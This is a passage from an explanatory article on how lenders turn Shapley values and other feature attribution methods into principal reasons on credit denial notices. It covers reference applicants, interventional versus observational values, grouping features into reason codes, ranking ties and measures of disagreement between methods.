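In the table, baseline Shapley gives the same attributions, 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, whether the penalty requires both faults or only one. Fixing one fault removes the entire penalty in the first model but none of it in the second. An applicant who wanted to know what to fix would need different advice in each case, and no one could tell from the attributions which case was hers. Integrated gradients also fail to distinguish the two models here. Single replacement does distinguish them, giving each fault 4 when both are required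 and 0 when either is enough.

A lender could reasonably reply that Regulation B requires it to account for the decision, not to tell applicants what to fix. But this reply depends on how "principal reasons" is read. Shanklin and colleagues argue that dividing joint effects supports the ranking only if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. The regulation does not define them that way. The notice doesn't report the shares either, so the applicant never sees that they add up to the score difference, as the efficiency axiom guarantees. Shanklin and colleagues add that a notice listing only delinquency and inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check a misreported utilization figure, though correcting it would help her more than fixing either listed fault. They do not recommend single replacement, because of the case where either fault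 alone is enough.

Zest AI takes the opposite view and calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain the decisions of machine-learning models. The uniqueness theorems can't support that claim. Zest AI itself uses integrated gradients for neural networks, which rests on different axioms from Baseline Shapley and can produce a different leading reason. The company's distinction between Shapley-based methods and surrogates is better supported, since Shapley-based methods query the model itself instead of replacing it with a simpler one. However, FinRegLab notes that exact SHAP values can take so much computation that lenders often use samples, and that too small a sample gives noisy results. Zest AI also cites experiments on how accurately the methods identify influential features, and this evidence doesn't depend on the axioms.

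### The question behind each number

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each attribution measures. Single replacement measures how much the applicant's score would improve if one item alone matched the reference. It works well for correcting errors, because usually only one entry on a credit file is wrong. It is a poor guide for an applicant with several faults, any one of which is enough to trigger the same penalty.

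Baseline Shapley measures each factor's share of the gap, giving equal weight to every order in which the factors can be switched. It suits a lender that must account for the whole gap without counting anything twice. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same ranking another way. For every possible group of factors, they replace the group's values with the reference's and record both how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group contains. Among notices of equal length, the Wells Fargo procedure picks the one with the highest correlation between these two quantities, under a particular weighting of the groups. For the original four-factor model, the correlation is about 0.69 for a notice with delinquency and inquiries, and 0.43 for one with short history and high utilization. Interventional tree-based SHAP computes the same shares, averaged over a group of references.

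Integrated gradients measure how much each factor contributes to the score gap as the whole profile shifts from the reference to the applicant in fixed proportions. This makes more sense for factors with meaningful intermediate values, such as utilization, than for yes-or-no items, such as a bankruptcy. LIME measures which features the score responds to near the applicant, to the extent that a simple model can capture this, and its results need a numerical definition of "near." A surrogate of the whole scorer describes the average behavior of a different model, so it doesn't belong in a notice about one person.

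A lender still can't determine from this which question the word "principal" refers to. Two methods can rank different features first without either being wrong, and computing either one more precisely won't show which ranking to use.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, also conclude that attribution methods have different goals, but they trace the disagreement mainly to the reference. They trained neural networks on simulated tabular data with known feature effects. Integrated gradients with average values as the reference, and methods that approximate Shapley values, tracked those effects closely. The data contained no interactions, so the experiment could not have produced the conflicts in the four-factor model, where the reference never changes. Their explanation is probably right for models that are additive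 or nearly so. It is consistent with how an ordinary scorecard behaves, since changing only the benchmark can change the leading reason.

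## Choosing the applicants to compare with

The four-factor applicant had one reference, a person with none of her faults, so the only choice left was how to divide the gap between them. A real lender must also choose the reference, and a different reference changes the gap. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore treats the reference as part of the question and argues that whoever wants the explanation should choose it deliberately. That choice is easy to skip because, according to FinRegLab, many SHAP programs by default compare each applicant with a random sample of the data used to build the model.

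### The candidates

Many lenders override this default and draw their references from approved applicants, because a notice has to explain a refusal. But some approved applicants have excellent credit and passed by a wide margin, so comparing a refused applicant with them can overstate how much she needed to improve. Approved applicants are also not one of the two groups in comment 5 to Regulation B, so a lender that uses them has to show that its results are similar enough to those of an approved method.

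Some lenders use everyone who applied, which the industry calls the through-the-door population. Comment 5 names this group, and its membership doesn't depend on the cutoff, but it includes the people the lender refused. A lender that refuses most applicants will turn down some whose scores are better than average. For them the gap has the wrong sign, and the attributions explain why they scored better than average.

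Comparing with applicants at or just above the cutoff, the other group in comment 5, avoids both problems. The gap is then roughly what the applicant lacked for approval. Shanklin and colleagues also favor tying the reference to the approval standard. However, the lender has to redraw the group whenever it moves the cutoff. Applicants also reach the cutoff in different ways. One may have late payments and low balances, while another has a clean record and cards near their limits, so an average of the two doesn't describe either applicant.

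A lender can narrow the group to near-cutoff applicants who resemble the one it refused. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares a loan applicant with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. Her loan was about twice as long as their average, which lowered her chances considerably. The amount she requested was also above average, but it slightly raised her chances. A US lender could not safely match on sex or race, but it could match on credit history. However, matched features tend to drop out of the explanation because the applicant and her references no longer differ on them.

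The strictest form of matching compares the applicant with the most similar profile that the model would approve, which shows her the smallest change that would have been enough. Nair and colleagues consider this the most favorable reference from her point of view, but they point out that the lender only estimates the boundary between approval and denial. A reference that differs for every applicant may also be hard to explain to customers.

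Other lenders compare every applicant with one fixed profile. Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly set each predictor in this profile at or near its best value, but they think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. FinRegLab reports that some lenders measure from the best achievable score, which is practical because the benchmark can stay the same when the cutoff changes with the economy or competition. On the scorecard, this benchmark made length of history the leading reason for nearly everyone. In a model with interactions, the best value of one feature may depend on the others, and the best-scoring profile may not match any real applicant.

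Median and average profiles can be just as artificial. Suppose half the reference applicants have only a short history (h = 1, u = 0) and half have only high utilization (h = 0, u = 1). None of them incurs the four-factor model's joint penalty, 4hu, but their average profile, with h = 0.5 and u = 0.5, incurs a penalty of 1.

### Filling in absent features

A lender that has picked its reference group must still decide how the Shapley calculation fills in absent features. The interventional method takes them from the references, regardless of the applicant's known features. The observational method, also called conditional, averages over people who share her known features. If S is the set of known features, the two versions are:

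- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional and conditional methods agree when the features are independent, but credit features seldom are. Suppose a model's log-odds are d + 3u, where d is delinquency and u is utilization, both measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Their correlation is 0.5, so applicants who are 2 above average on one are, on average, 1 above on the other. An applicant with d = 2 and u = 1 has log-odds 5 above average. The interventional method attributes 2 to delinquency and 3 to utilization, the same amounts we get by subtracting the average applicant's value of each term from hers.

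The observational method uses the known feature to estimate the unknown one. If we know only that d = 2, we expect u = 1 and log-odds of 5. If we know only that u = 1, we expect d = 0.5 and log-odds of 3.5. Delinquency therefore adds 5 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, an average of 3.25. Utilization adds 3.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, because its value is exactly what we would expect from her delinquency. Its average is 1.75, so delinquency replaces utilization as the leading reason.

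Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The second term causes most of the dispute. If the model ignores delinquency and its log-odds are 3u, the observational method still gives delinquency 1.5, the same as utilization. Regulation B lets a lender state only factors that the system scored, so the observational method could put an unlawful reason on the notice.

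*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* makes a causal argument for the interventional method. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how they affect one another in the applicant's life. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it by hand without disturbing the others, which the interventional method does by drawing the absent features independently. Rozenfeld, who works at the lender Capital One, adds that with two features, the observational values are the average of those from two causal stories, one in which delinquency drives utilization and one in which utilization drives delinquency. Rozenfeld concludes that the observational method treats correlation as causation and is unsound. That conclusion follows only if the values are read as causal effects. They are reasonable as a description of what the features reveal about each other, since a person with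 a bad payment record probably does have high balances.

Critics of the interventional method object that it scores people who could not exist. Rozenfeld, who favors the method, concedes that it might create a driver's license holder too young to drive. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm this does in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features that normally agreed with one another. In 1% of the records, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation had to rank those five features on top. The interventional method ranked them incorrectly for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The observational method failed far less often.

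Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values hardly changed. An examiner looking for discrimination would learn more from the observational values, because the second network could still reach the same results through features correlated with sex. The interventional value of zero is the better answer if the report is meant to state which features the model scored.

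In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose using interventional values to explain a particular model and observational values to learn about the world through it. To support the first recommendation, they fitted a logistic regression to peer-to-peer loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set up to ten of them to their averages in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. In a less circular test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40.

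Researchers still disagree about whether to use the interventional or the observational method. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the common tree-based software default to the interventional method, and repeats the criticism that this method inflates the importance of correlated features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational method "standard". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend that anyone who publishes attributions report which method they used, along with the reference.

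For an adverse action notice, the interventional method seems better, because the notice must describe what the model scored. A lender can make the artificial applicants more plausible by switching closely related features together, as Nair and colleagues advise for strongly correlated predictors. The lender can also choose references who resemble the applicant, but the features on which they match will again receive no attribution.

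### A simulated credit bureau

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the leading reason changes when an applicant is compared with similar applicants near the cutoff instead of random ones. They simulated credit records with six groups of features: revolving credit (the limit, balance and utilization of accounts such as credit cards), delinquency, file age, recent credit seeking, installment debt and public records. Three hidden factors, including financial stress, made the groups correlated. They wrote the formula for default themselves, so they knew every applicant's true log-odds.

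They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records in each replicate. Each time they trained a boosted-tree model on 100,000 records, set a cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 of the refusals. Approved applicants within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff formed the near-cutoff band, which held between 2,199 and 2,564 people. Each refused applicant had 50 references from this band, selected in one of two ways:

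- at random
- by similarity, taking those who landed in the same leaf as the applicant in the most trees

The program used grouped Baseline Shapley, which switches all the features in a group at once. Six groups give only 64 mixtures, so the program could compute the values exactly for each reference and average them.

With random references, delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of refused applicants and revolving credit for 26%. Switching to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the random references and replaced the fitted model with the true formula, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants (91.8% to 94.2% across the replicates). The choice of references therefore changed the leading reason almost five times as often as the model's errors did. Using different boosted-tree software with the same references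 changed it for only 3% to 6% of applicants.

Many of the individual changes canceled out, so the overall mix of reasons changed little. With similar references, delinquency was the main reason for 51% of applicants and revolving credit for 33%, shifts of only six or seven percentage points. A lender that monitors only how often it gives each reason would miss the changes that canceled out.

The 32% probably overstates the effect on the notices. It counts changes at the top of the ranking, but a notice with room for four reasons could still list the same factors in a different order. Some changes may also be due to the random choice of 50 people, especially where two groups of features were nearly tied.

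### One applicant against two groups

One simulated applicant has an account at least 90 days past due, was last delinquent a month ago, and uses 53% of her revolving limit. The table compares her with the averages of each reference set and gives the attributions in log-odds.

| | Applicant | Random near-cutoff references | Similar near-cutoff references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
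| Revolving limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Accounts 30+ days past due | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90+ days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| *Attribution to delinquency* | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| *Attribution to revolving credit* | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| *Attribution to file age* | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| *Other three groups together* | | −0.44 | +0.01 |
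| *Total gap* | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random reference applicants use as much of their credit limits as she does, so revolving credit contributes almost nothing to the gap. Only 54% of them have any delinquency, and it is rarely serious. Delinquency therefore contributes 1.87, which is more than the whole gap, and features on which she does better offset the excess.

Every one of the similar references has a delinquency, and 40% have an account at least 90 days past due. Her record stands out less against theirs, so the attribution to delinquency drops to 0.61. The total gap hardly changes, because both sets of references come from the same narrow band of scores. The other attributions must therefore rise by about as much in total as the one for delinquency falls. People who narrowly pass despite late payments tend to make up for them in other ways. These references use only 27% of their limits,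 so revolving credit now has the largest attribution, at 1.14.

Her notice would also change. Only delinquency and file age count against her when she is compared with the random references, while delinquency and revolving credit account for nearly all of the gap when she is compared with the similar ones. Using the random references, the lender could tell her that length of credit history was a principal reason, even though her oldest account is more than 24 years old. This result comes from the simulation's default formula, which is designed to make younger files less risky when utilization is high. Sudjianto and Burakov warn against treating it as a fact about lending.

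This applicant was chosen because her attributions moved the most among those whose leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit. The same change occurred for about 45 applicants per replicate, or 11%, though their random and similar references differed less sharply than hers. For this group, average utilization was 53% among the random references and 38% among the similar ones, while the average number of accounts 30 or more days past due was 0.61 among the random references and 1.02 among the similar ones. For another 5% of applicants, the leading reason changed from revolving credit to delinquency.

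### Evidence of default is a separate question

A lender might hope to avoid the choice of references by measuring how much each part of the record says about the risk of default. Scorecard builders have long used weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more common a band is among people who default than among people who do not. It has the same value for everyone in the band. The main subject of Sudjianto and Burakov's paper is a conditional version that depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

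W = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given the record without this group of features

Suppose the default rate is 10% among people with the same record as the applicant apart from revolving credit, and the applicant's revolving credit raises it to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence is ln 2.25, or 0.81.

For the applicant in the table, conditional weight of evidence is 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, whichever references the lender uses. Sudjianto and Burakov say that conditional weight of evidence is not an adverse action reason, so the higher value for delinquency does not break the tie. It measures how informative a feature is about default in a population, whereas the notice must account for the score that the lender's model gave. If a file records the same delinquency in two features, each has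 a conditional weight of zero, because either one makes the other redundant. A lender that ranked reasons this way could leave out the delinquency even if it caused the denial.

The measure also depends on the population chosen. Lenders usually observe repayment only for applicants they accepted. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an earlier approval policy and calculated the true values for the accepted population alone, the average for refused applicants rose by 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

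Conditional weight of evidence is still useful to an analyst who wants to understand a file. The best estimation method tested uses the full model's predicted probabilities to work out the risk without the group in question. Its typical error was well below the variation between applicants for revolving credit (0.17) and delinquency (0.18), but almost as large as that variation for installment debt. The method also recovered most of the built-in reversal in file age, whereas ordinary weight of evidence had the right sign only 28% of the time where file age mattered appreciably.

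### From simulated to real applicants

The comparison between references and model error depends on how well the model fits. Here the model predicted default almost as well as the true formula, so a lender with a poorer model or less data should expect model error to change more reasons. The simulation also leaves out much of the missing data in real credit files, their monthly histories, and changes in the applicant pool. It does provide some evidence against the objection to artificial applicants, because the model's typical error on mixtures of applicant and reference was 0.24 to 0.27 log-odds, about the same as on the unmixed refused applicants in the simulation. Switching whole groups probably helped, since it kept each balance with its limit.

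Sudjianto and Burakov also applied the method to real credit records of borrowers with home equity lines of credit (HELOC), released by the scoring company FICO. They had 9,443 usable records with 21 features in six groups. The records include whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind, but no lending decisions or stated reasons, so the researchers set a cutoff that approved half the applicants. Delinquency was the main reason for 39% of the refusals, revolving credit for 32% and file age for 20%.

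The same two groups lead as in the simulation, which is mildly reassuring about the simulation's realism. But nobody knows the true formula for these borrowers, and the 30 references for each applicant came from near-cutoff bands of only 45 to 76 people. Any two sets of references would share many people, so these data are a poor test of how much the choice of references matters. The 32% figure comes from the simulation alone. A large lender could calculate its own figure by running both comparisons on its past refusals, without knowing the true formula or who later defaulted.

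## Grouping variables and cutting the list to four

The six groups of features in that simulation were part of its design. A real lender has to group the features itself, often from hundreds of them, and then express the result in about four phrases. These choices can change the leading reason even if the model, the attribution method and the references stay the same.

### From features to phrases

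A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "recent delinquencies", that stands for one or more features. A typical procedure, close to one that FinRegLab describes, has six steps:

1. Assign each feature to one reason code.
2. Compute an attribution for each feature.
3. Add up the attributions under each code.
4. Drop the codes whose total favors the applicant.
5. Sort the rest and keep the top four or five.
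6. Word the codes so that the applicant can understand them.

In FinRegLab's example of adding up attributions, four of an applicant's eight largest attributions are for late card payments. Bank-card and retail-card delinquencies get 0.20 each for the last 30 days and 0.15 each for the last 90 days. Current utilization, average utilization, unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy get 0.10 each. The first two columns of results below follow FinRegLab's example, and the third shows the results if the lender splits the delinquency code by period.

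| Place | No grouping | One delinquency code | Two delinquency codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank cards, 30 days (0.20) | Card delinquencies (0.70) | Card delinquencies, 30 days (0.40) |
| 2 | Retail cards, 30 days (0.20) | Utilization (0.20) | Card delinquencies, 90 days (0.30) |
| 3 | Bank cards, 90 days (0.15) | Unsecured balances (0.10) | Utilization (0.20) |
| 4 | Retail cards, 90 days (0.15) | Bankruptcy (0.10) | Unsecured balances or bankruptcy (0.10 each) |

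Without grouping, all four reasons would be about late card payments, and the applicant would learn nothing about her utilization, her debts or the bankruptcy. If two of the four codes are for delinquency, the list must leave out either her debts or the bankruptcy.

The ranking also depends on whether the lender adds up related variables before or after dropping the favorable ones. Suppose current utilization counts against an applicant by 0.30 and average utilization counts in her favor by 0.25. If the lender adds first, utilization totals 0.05 against her and probably misses the list. If the lender drops favorable variables first, utilization keeps the full 0.30 and may top the list. Adding first is more accurate, because her lower average did count in her favor.

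### Near-duplicates

In FinRegLab's example, similar features fill up the list, but they can also keep an important theme off it. Suppose a model uses six similar measures of utilization and each gets 0.10, while late payments get 0.25, inquiries 0.20, file age 0.15 and the number of accounts 0.12. None of the utilization measures is in the top four, but if they are grouped under a single code, utilization ranks first, with 0.60 of a total gap of 1.32.

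Near-duplicate features occur even in small models. Nair and colleagues' ten predictors include the percentage of open accounts with over 50% utilization and the same percentage for credit cards alone. How a model divides its weight between such features can depend on chance in training. If features u and v are always equal, the formulas 3u, 3v and 1.5u + 1.5v give identical predictions. When both features go from 0 to 1, Baseline Shapley attributes 3, 0 or 1.5 to u, depending on the formula, but always 3 to the pair.

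Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, warn that informative but overlapping features can fall to the bottom of a ranking while less useful independent ones move up. Their 2021 paper, *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, also proves that grouping can remove the need to choose between interventional and observational Shapley values. If the groups are independent of one another, both methods give each group the same attribution, and if the groups are only weakly related, the results are close. Credit data meet the independence condition only partly.

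In the four-factor example, delinquency scored 3, inquiries 2.5, and short history and high utilization 2 each. If one code covers both history and utilization, it scores 4 and ranks first, and inquiries drop off a two-reason notice. But a code that combined delinquency and inquiries would score 5.5 and rank above it. Codes that cover more features tend to rank higher, so the lender partly determines the ranking when it draws up the codes.

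The lender therefore needs a reason for each grouping. FinRegLab suggests starting with features derived from the same input, such as the average, minimum and maximum card balance. Some lenders then look for correlated features, but FinRegLab says correlation alone does not justify a shared code. It also urges care when a code combines substantially different features or data from different sources. By that standard, the code for history and utilization is doubtful because they are different facts about the applicant, although the model penalizes them only in combination, which is an argument for reporting them together.

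### Adding up attributions or grouping first

Most lenders seem to compute attributions for single features and then add them up by code. FinRegLab calls the addition valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. The sum is the total of the features' shares, but it can differ from the result of group Shapley, which switches whole groups at once, as in the simulated credit bureau.

Suppose a model adds 6hud to the log-odds, where h, u and d equal 1 if the applicant has a short history, high utilization and a delinquency, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The penalty of 6 then applies only to applicants with all three. Each feature is the last to switch in one third of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 2, and h and u add up to 4. If h and u switch together as a group, the group and delinquency each come last in half of the orders, so each gets 3. If recent inquiries add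 another 3.5 on their own, history and utilization are the leading reason when the lender adds their separate attributions, but inquiries are the leading reason when it groups the two features first.

With Baseline Shapley, when several features produce an effect only in combination, adding up the features' individual attributions gives each group a share proportional to how many of those features it contains, whereas group Shapley gives every group involved an equal share. The two results can differ only when three or more features interact.

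Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are independent. They use observational Shapley values, so correlation between groups can also make the calculations differ. In their simulations with a linear model, adding products of two features from different groups did not create a difference, but stronger correlation did. A nonlinear model with pairwise interactions between groups showed a large difference even when the features were independent. The rule above does not predict this difference, though some of it may be sampling error, because they estimated each expected value from 1,000 random draws.

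Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue for grouping variables first because the sum of separate attributions can depend on how a lender records the same facts. In one example, a model uses one other feature and two counts of late payments, those under three months late and the serious ones over three months late. The applicant has only serious late payments, which get about half of the predicted probability of default. If the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number of serious ones, both counts are above zero, and together they get about two thirds. The model makes the same predictions either way, and group Shapley gives one half in both cases. But the model is additive in log-odds, so the sums differ only because the example explains the probability. A lender that explains log-odds, as Nair and colleagues recommend, would get the same sum either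 way.

In a test on a public credit dataset, Chen and colleagues also made one of a borrower's late payments more serious, changing it from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days. The summed attribution to late payments went down under both Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, which would be hard to defend to an examiner. It did not go down when they grouped the variables first.

Grouping first suits a notice better because the notice lists codes, not features. It also saves computation because it leaves fewer mixtures to score. But a code's attribution can change when the lender regroups *other* features. In the 6hud example, delinquency rises from 2 to 3 only because history and utilization now share a code.

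### Owen values

A group's attribution doesn't show which of its features to name. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large attribution to revolving credit could come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features, give attributions for both the group and each feature in it. They average only over orders in which the features in each group switch one right after another.

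For 6hud, there are four such orders: h-u-d, u-h-d, d-h-u and d-u-h. Delinquency comes last in two and gets 3, while h and u come last in one each and get 1.5. The group total for h and u is 3, as in group Shapley, but the lender can still compare the two features. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values for this reason, using a fraud model in which several features carry the same kind of evidence. According to FinRegLab, some lenders have begun to use them for similar or correlated variables.

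Owen values still split credit arbitrarily between near-duplicate features. If u and v are always equal and share a code, the split depends on which of the equivalent formulas the model happened to learn. The ranking of codes is therefore safer than the ranking of features within a code.

### Too few or too many

Some models learn that applicants with very few or very many credit accounts are riskier. Suppose risk is lowest at six accounts, and having n accounts adds 0.05 × (n − 6)² to the log-odds. Compared with a reference applicant who has six accounts, an applicant with one and an applicant with eleven both get an attribution of 1.25. The attribution shows that the number of accounts counted against them, but "too many accounts" would be false for the applicant with one.

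A neutral phrase such as "number of accounts" is accurate for both, and Regulation B doesn't require the lender to give the direction. But the neutral phrase doesn't much help someone who wants to improve her record. The lender could instead write two phrases and choose between them based on whether the applicant has more or fewer than six accounts.

Another solution is a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises. The same wording of the reason is then correct for every applicant, but FinRegLab warns that the model may predict less well if the true relationship is U-shaped. Lenders can constrain only some features. Nair and colleagues fixed the direction for the age of the oldest account but not for total debt or the two overlapping utilization measures.

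FinRegLab suggests looking for U-shapes with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. An average can hide effects that reverse for some applicants. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a young credit file raises risk if utilization is below about 18% and lowers it if utilization is higher. "Credit history too short" can therefore be right for one applicant and wrong for another whose file is the same age. A lender that states whether a value was too high or too low needs to check the direction for each applicant, for example by changing the value and scoring the applicant again.

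### Ties for the last place

When a lender estimates Shapley values from samples, two runs for the same applicant can produce different lists. Suppose the fourth-ranked code has a true value of 0.31 and the fifth 0.29, and individual samples for each have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 independent samples per code, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 0.025, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.035. The true difference is only 0.02, so the estimates put the two codes in the wrong order about 29% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the lender would need about 3,400 samples per code. If the true difference were half as large, the lender would need four times as many.

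Fixing the random seed makes the software produce the same list every time, but it doesn't make the list more likely to be right. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers a better check, a test that accepts a top four only if each feature on the list scores significantly higher than every feature left off. A stricter version also tests the order within the list. The paper's sampling procedures continue until the list passes at a chosen error rate.

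In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) designed a faster procedure at J.P. Morgan with credit denials in mind. It concentrates on the features nearest the cutoff and stops once their confidence intervals overlap by no more than a set tolerance. This procedure and a related method needed, on average, about a fifth as many samples as standard methods on common credit datasets. Goldwasser and Hooker note that, because of the tolerance, the procedure may return a feature that is close to the true top four but not in it. With a tolerance of 0.02, either code in the example would be acceptable.

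The size of the gap at the cutoff matters whenever someone keeps only the top few items. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for choosing which passages to keep in a language model's prompt. The number of samples it needs depends on the gap between the last passage kept and the first one dropped.

More samples cannot break an exact tie, such as the one between unsecured balances and bankruptcy when delinquencies have two codes. The official comments set no maximum, so the lender could list both. If it lists only one, it should choose by a rule set in advance.

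### Bins, categories and ratios

The way a lender encodes a feature can also change its rank. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained boosted-tree models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then sorted age into bands, retrained the models and compared the SHAP rankings. Age moved by up to 20 places for some people. When it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Age generally ranked higher with more bands. Merging racial categories lowered the average attribution to race in every version they tried.

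These results mix two effects, because a model trained on coarse age bands may really depend less on age. In another example, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, divided age into 12 bands of equal width, and replaced one person's age with the median of her band. Age fell from first place to fifth. This single case, which uses income data rather than credit data, shows that encoding can matter a great deal but not how often it changes a credit notice.

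The same thing could happen with a credit feature. If a model adds 2u for utilization u, this term differs by 0.42 between an applicant at 62% and a reference at 41%. Splitting utilization into five equal bands and replacing each value with its band's midpoint changes the difference to 0.40. With three bands, both values fall in the middle one, so utilization gets an attribution of zero.

Replacing a feature with a ratio can change the ranking even when no information is lost. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model of company bankruptcy adds 3 × assets + 4 × earnings to the log-odds. If both are 5 and the reference has zero for each, assets get 15 and earnings get 20. A lender could instead record assets and the ratio of earnings to assets, which makes the second term 4 × assets × ratio. With the reference's ratio set to zero, Baseline Shapley splits this term equally, so assets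 get 25 and the ratio gets 10. The model's predictions are the same, but assets now rank first. A code that covers both features gets 35 either way, so grouping protects against this kind of recoding, though not against bands that are too coarse.

### Broad codes or narrow ones

The main argument for broad codes is that they are more stable. In FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), explanation tools agreed much more often on the most important features once the researchers accounted for related and correlated features. The report compares this to a large box of crayons. Three lenders might list crimson, cherry and ruby as their top reasons in slightly different orders, while a fourth lists "red" and has room for blue and green.

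However, some of the extra agreement arises simply because there are fewer items to choose from. If there are 100 features, two random lists of four share 0.16 items on average. If there are only six codes, they share 2.7. With a single code called "credit record", every method would agree and the applicant would learn nothing. Better agreement after grouping is therefore weak evidence that the reasons are accurate.

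Broad codes are also easier to read. FinRegLab's 2026 framework gives the example of a notice that lists delinquencies in the past 30 days, 90 days, 120 days and year, when all four refer to one payment missed two weeks ago. But reducing a decision to four phrases loses far more detail when the model has 1,500 inputs than when it has 15, and a broad code can hide a factor the lender would prefer not to mention.

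Narrow codes work better for correcting errors. An applicant who never had a mortgage will see that "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" is wrong, but she might not notice the error if the code is "delinquent credit obligations". The choice is less clear for education. The narrow phrase could lead a borrower who does have a mortgage to pay it first and fall behind on her cards, which may hurt her score just as much. Some lenders compromise with phrases such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which omit the type of loan but distinguish delinquencies in the past year from older ones.

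The lender could rank broad codes, where the attributions are more stable, and then add a specific detail to each code it reports. The detail should preferably be an entry in the credit file rather than a model variable, because near-duplicate variables often draw on the same entries. An applicant can check "late payments, including one on a store card in March" against her own records, however the model divided the weight among its delinquency variables.

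## Measuring how far the methods disagree

A lender that has ranked an applicant's factors in two ways can compare just the top of the lists or the whole lists, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures of agreement. Four of them look only at the top k features on each list, and each is a fraction of those k places:

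- *Feature agreement* is the fraction of features that are on both lists.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the feature to be in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* requires it to push the score in the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires both.

The other two measures cover every feature, or any set the user picks. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

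For the four-factor applicant, Baseline Shapley ranked delinquency first and inquiries second, with short history and high utilization tied for third. Single replacement moved short history and high utilization to the top.

| Measure | Top 2 | Top 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
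| Rank correlation | | | −0.78 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | | | 0.33 |

Two notices would share no reasons if each had room for two, but would list the same factors if each had room for four. The correlation is −0.78 when tied features each get the average of the ranks they share. Software that orders tied features arbitrarily would report −0.6 or −0.8.

Feature agreement matters more for a notice than correlation over all features. Suppose a model has 40 features and the notice lists the top four. If a second method swaps the first method's top four with its next four, the rank correlation is 0.99, but the two notices share no reasons. If the second method instead keeps the top four and reverses the other 36, the correlation is −0.46, but the notices are identical.

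*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a milder version of this with real data, comparing rankings across 20 random seeds. Over all 47 features, a linear model had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five, because their rankings varied mostly among features that hardly mattered.

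A lender would need to adapt Krishna and colleagues' measures slightly. They rank features by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, so a factor that helped the applicant can take one of the top k places. The lender should drop those factors first, compare reason codes instead of features, and set k to the number of reasons on its notice. Rank agreement matters less, since the official comments don't require a particular order.

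### The study that named the problem

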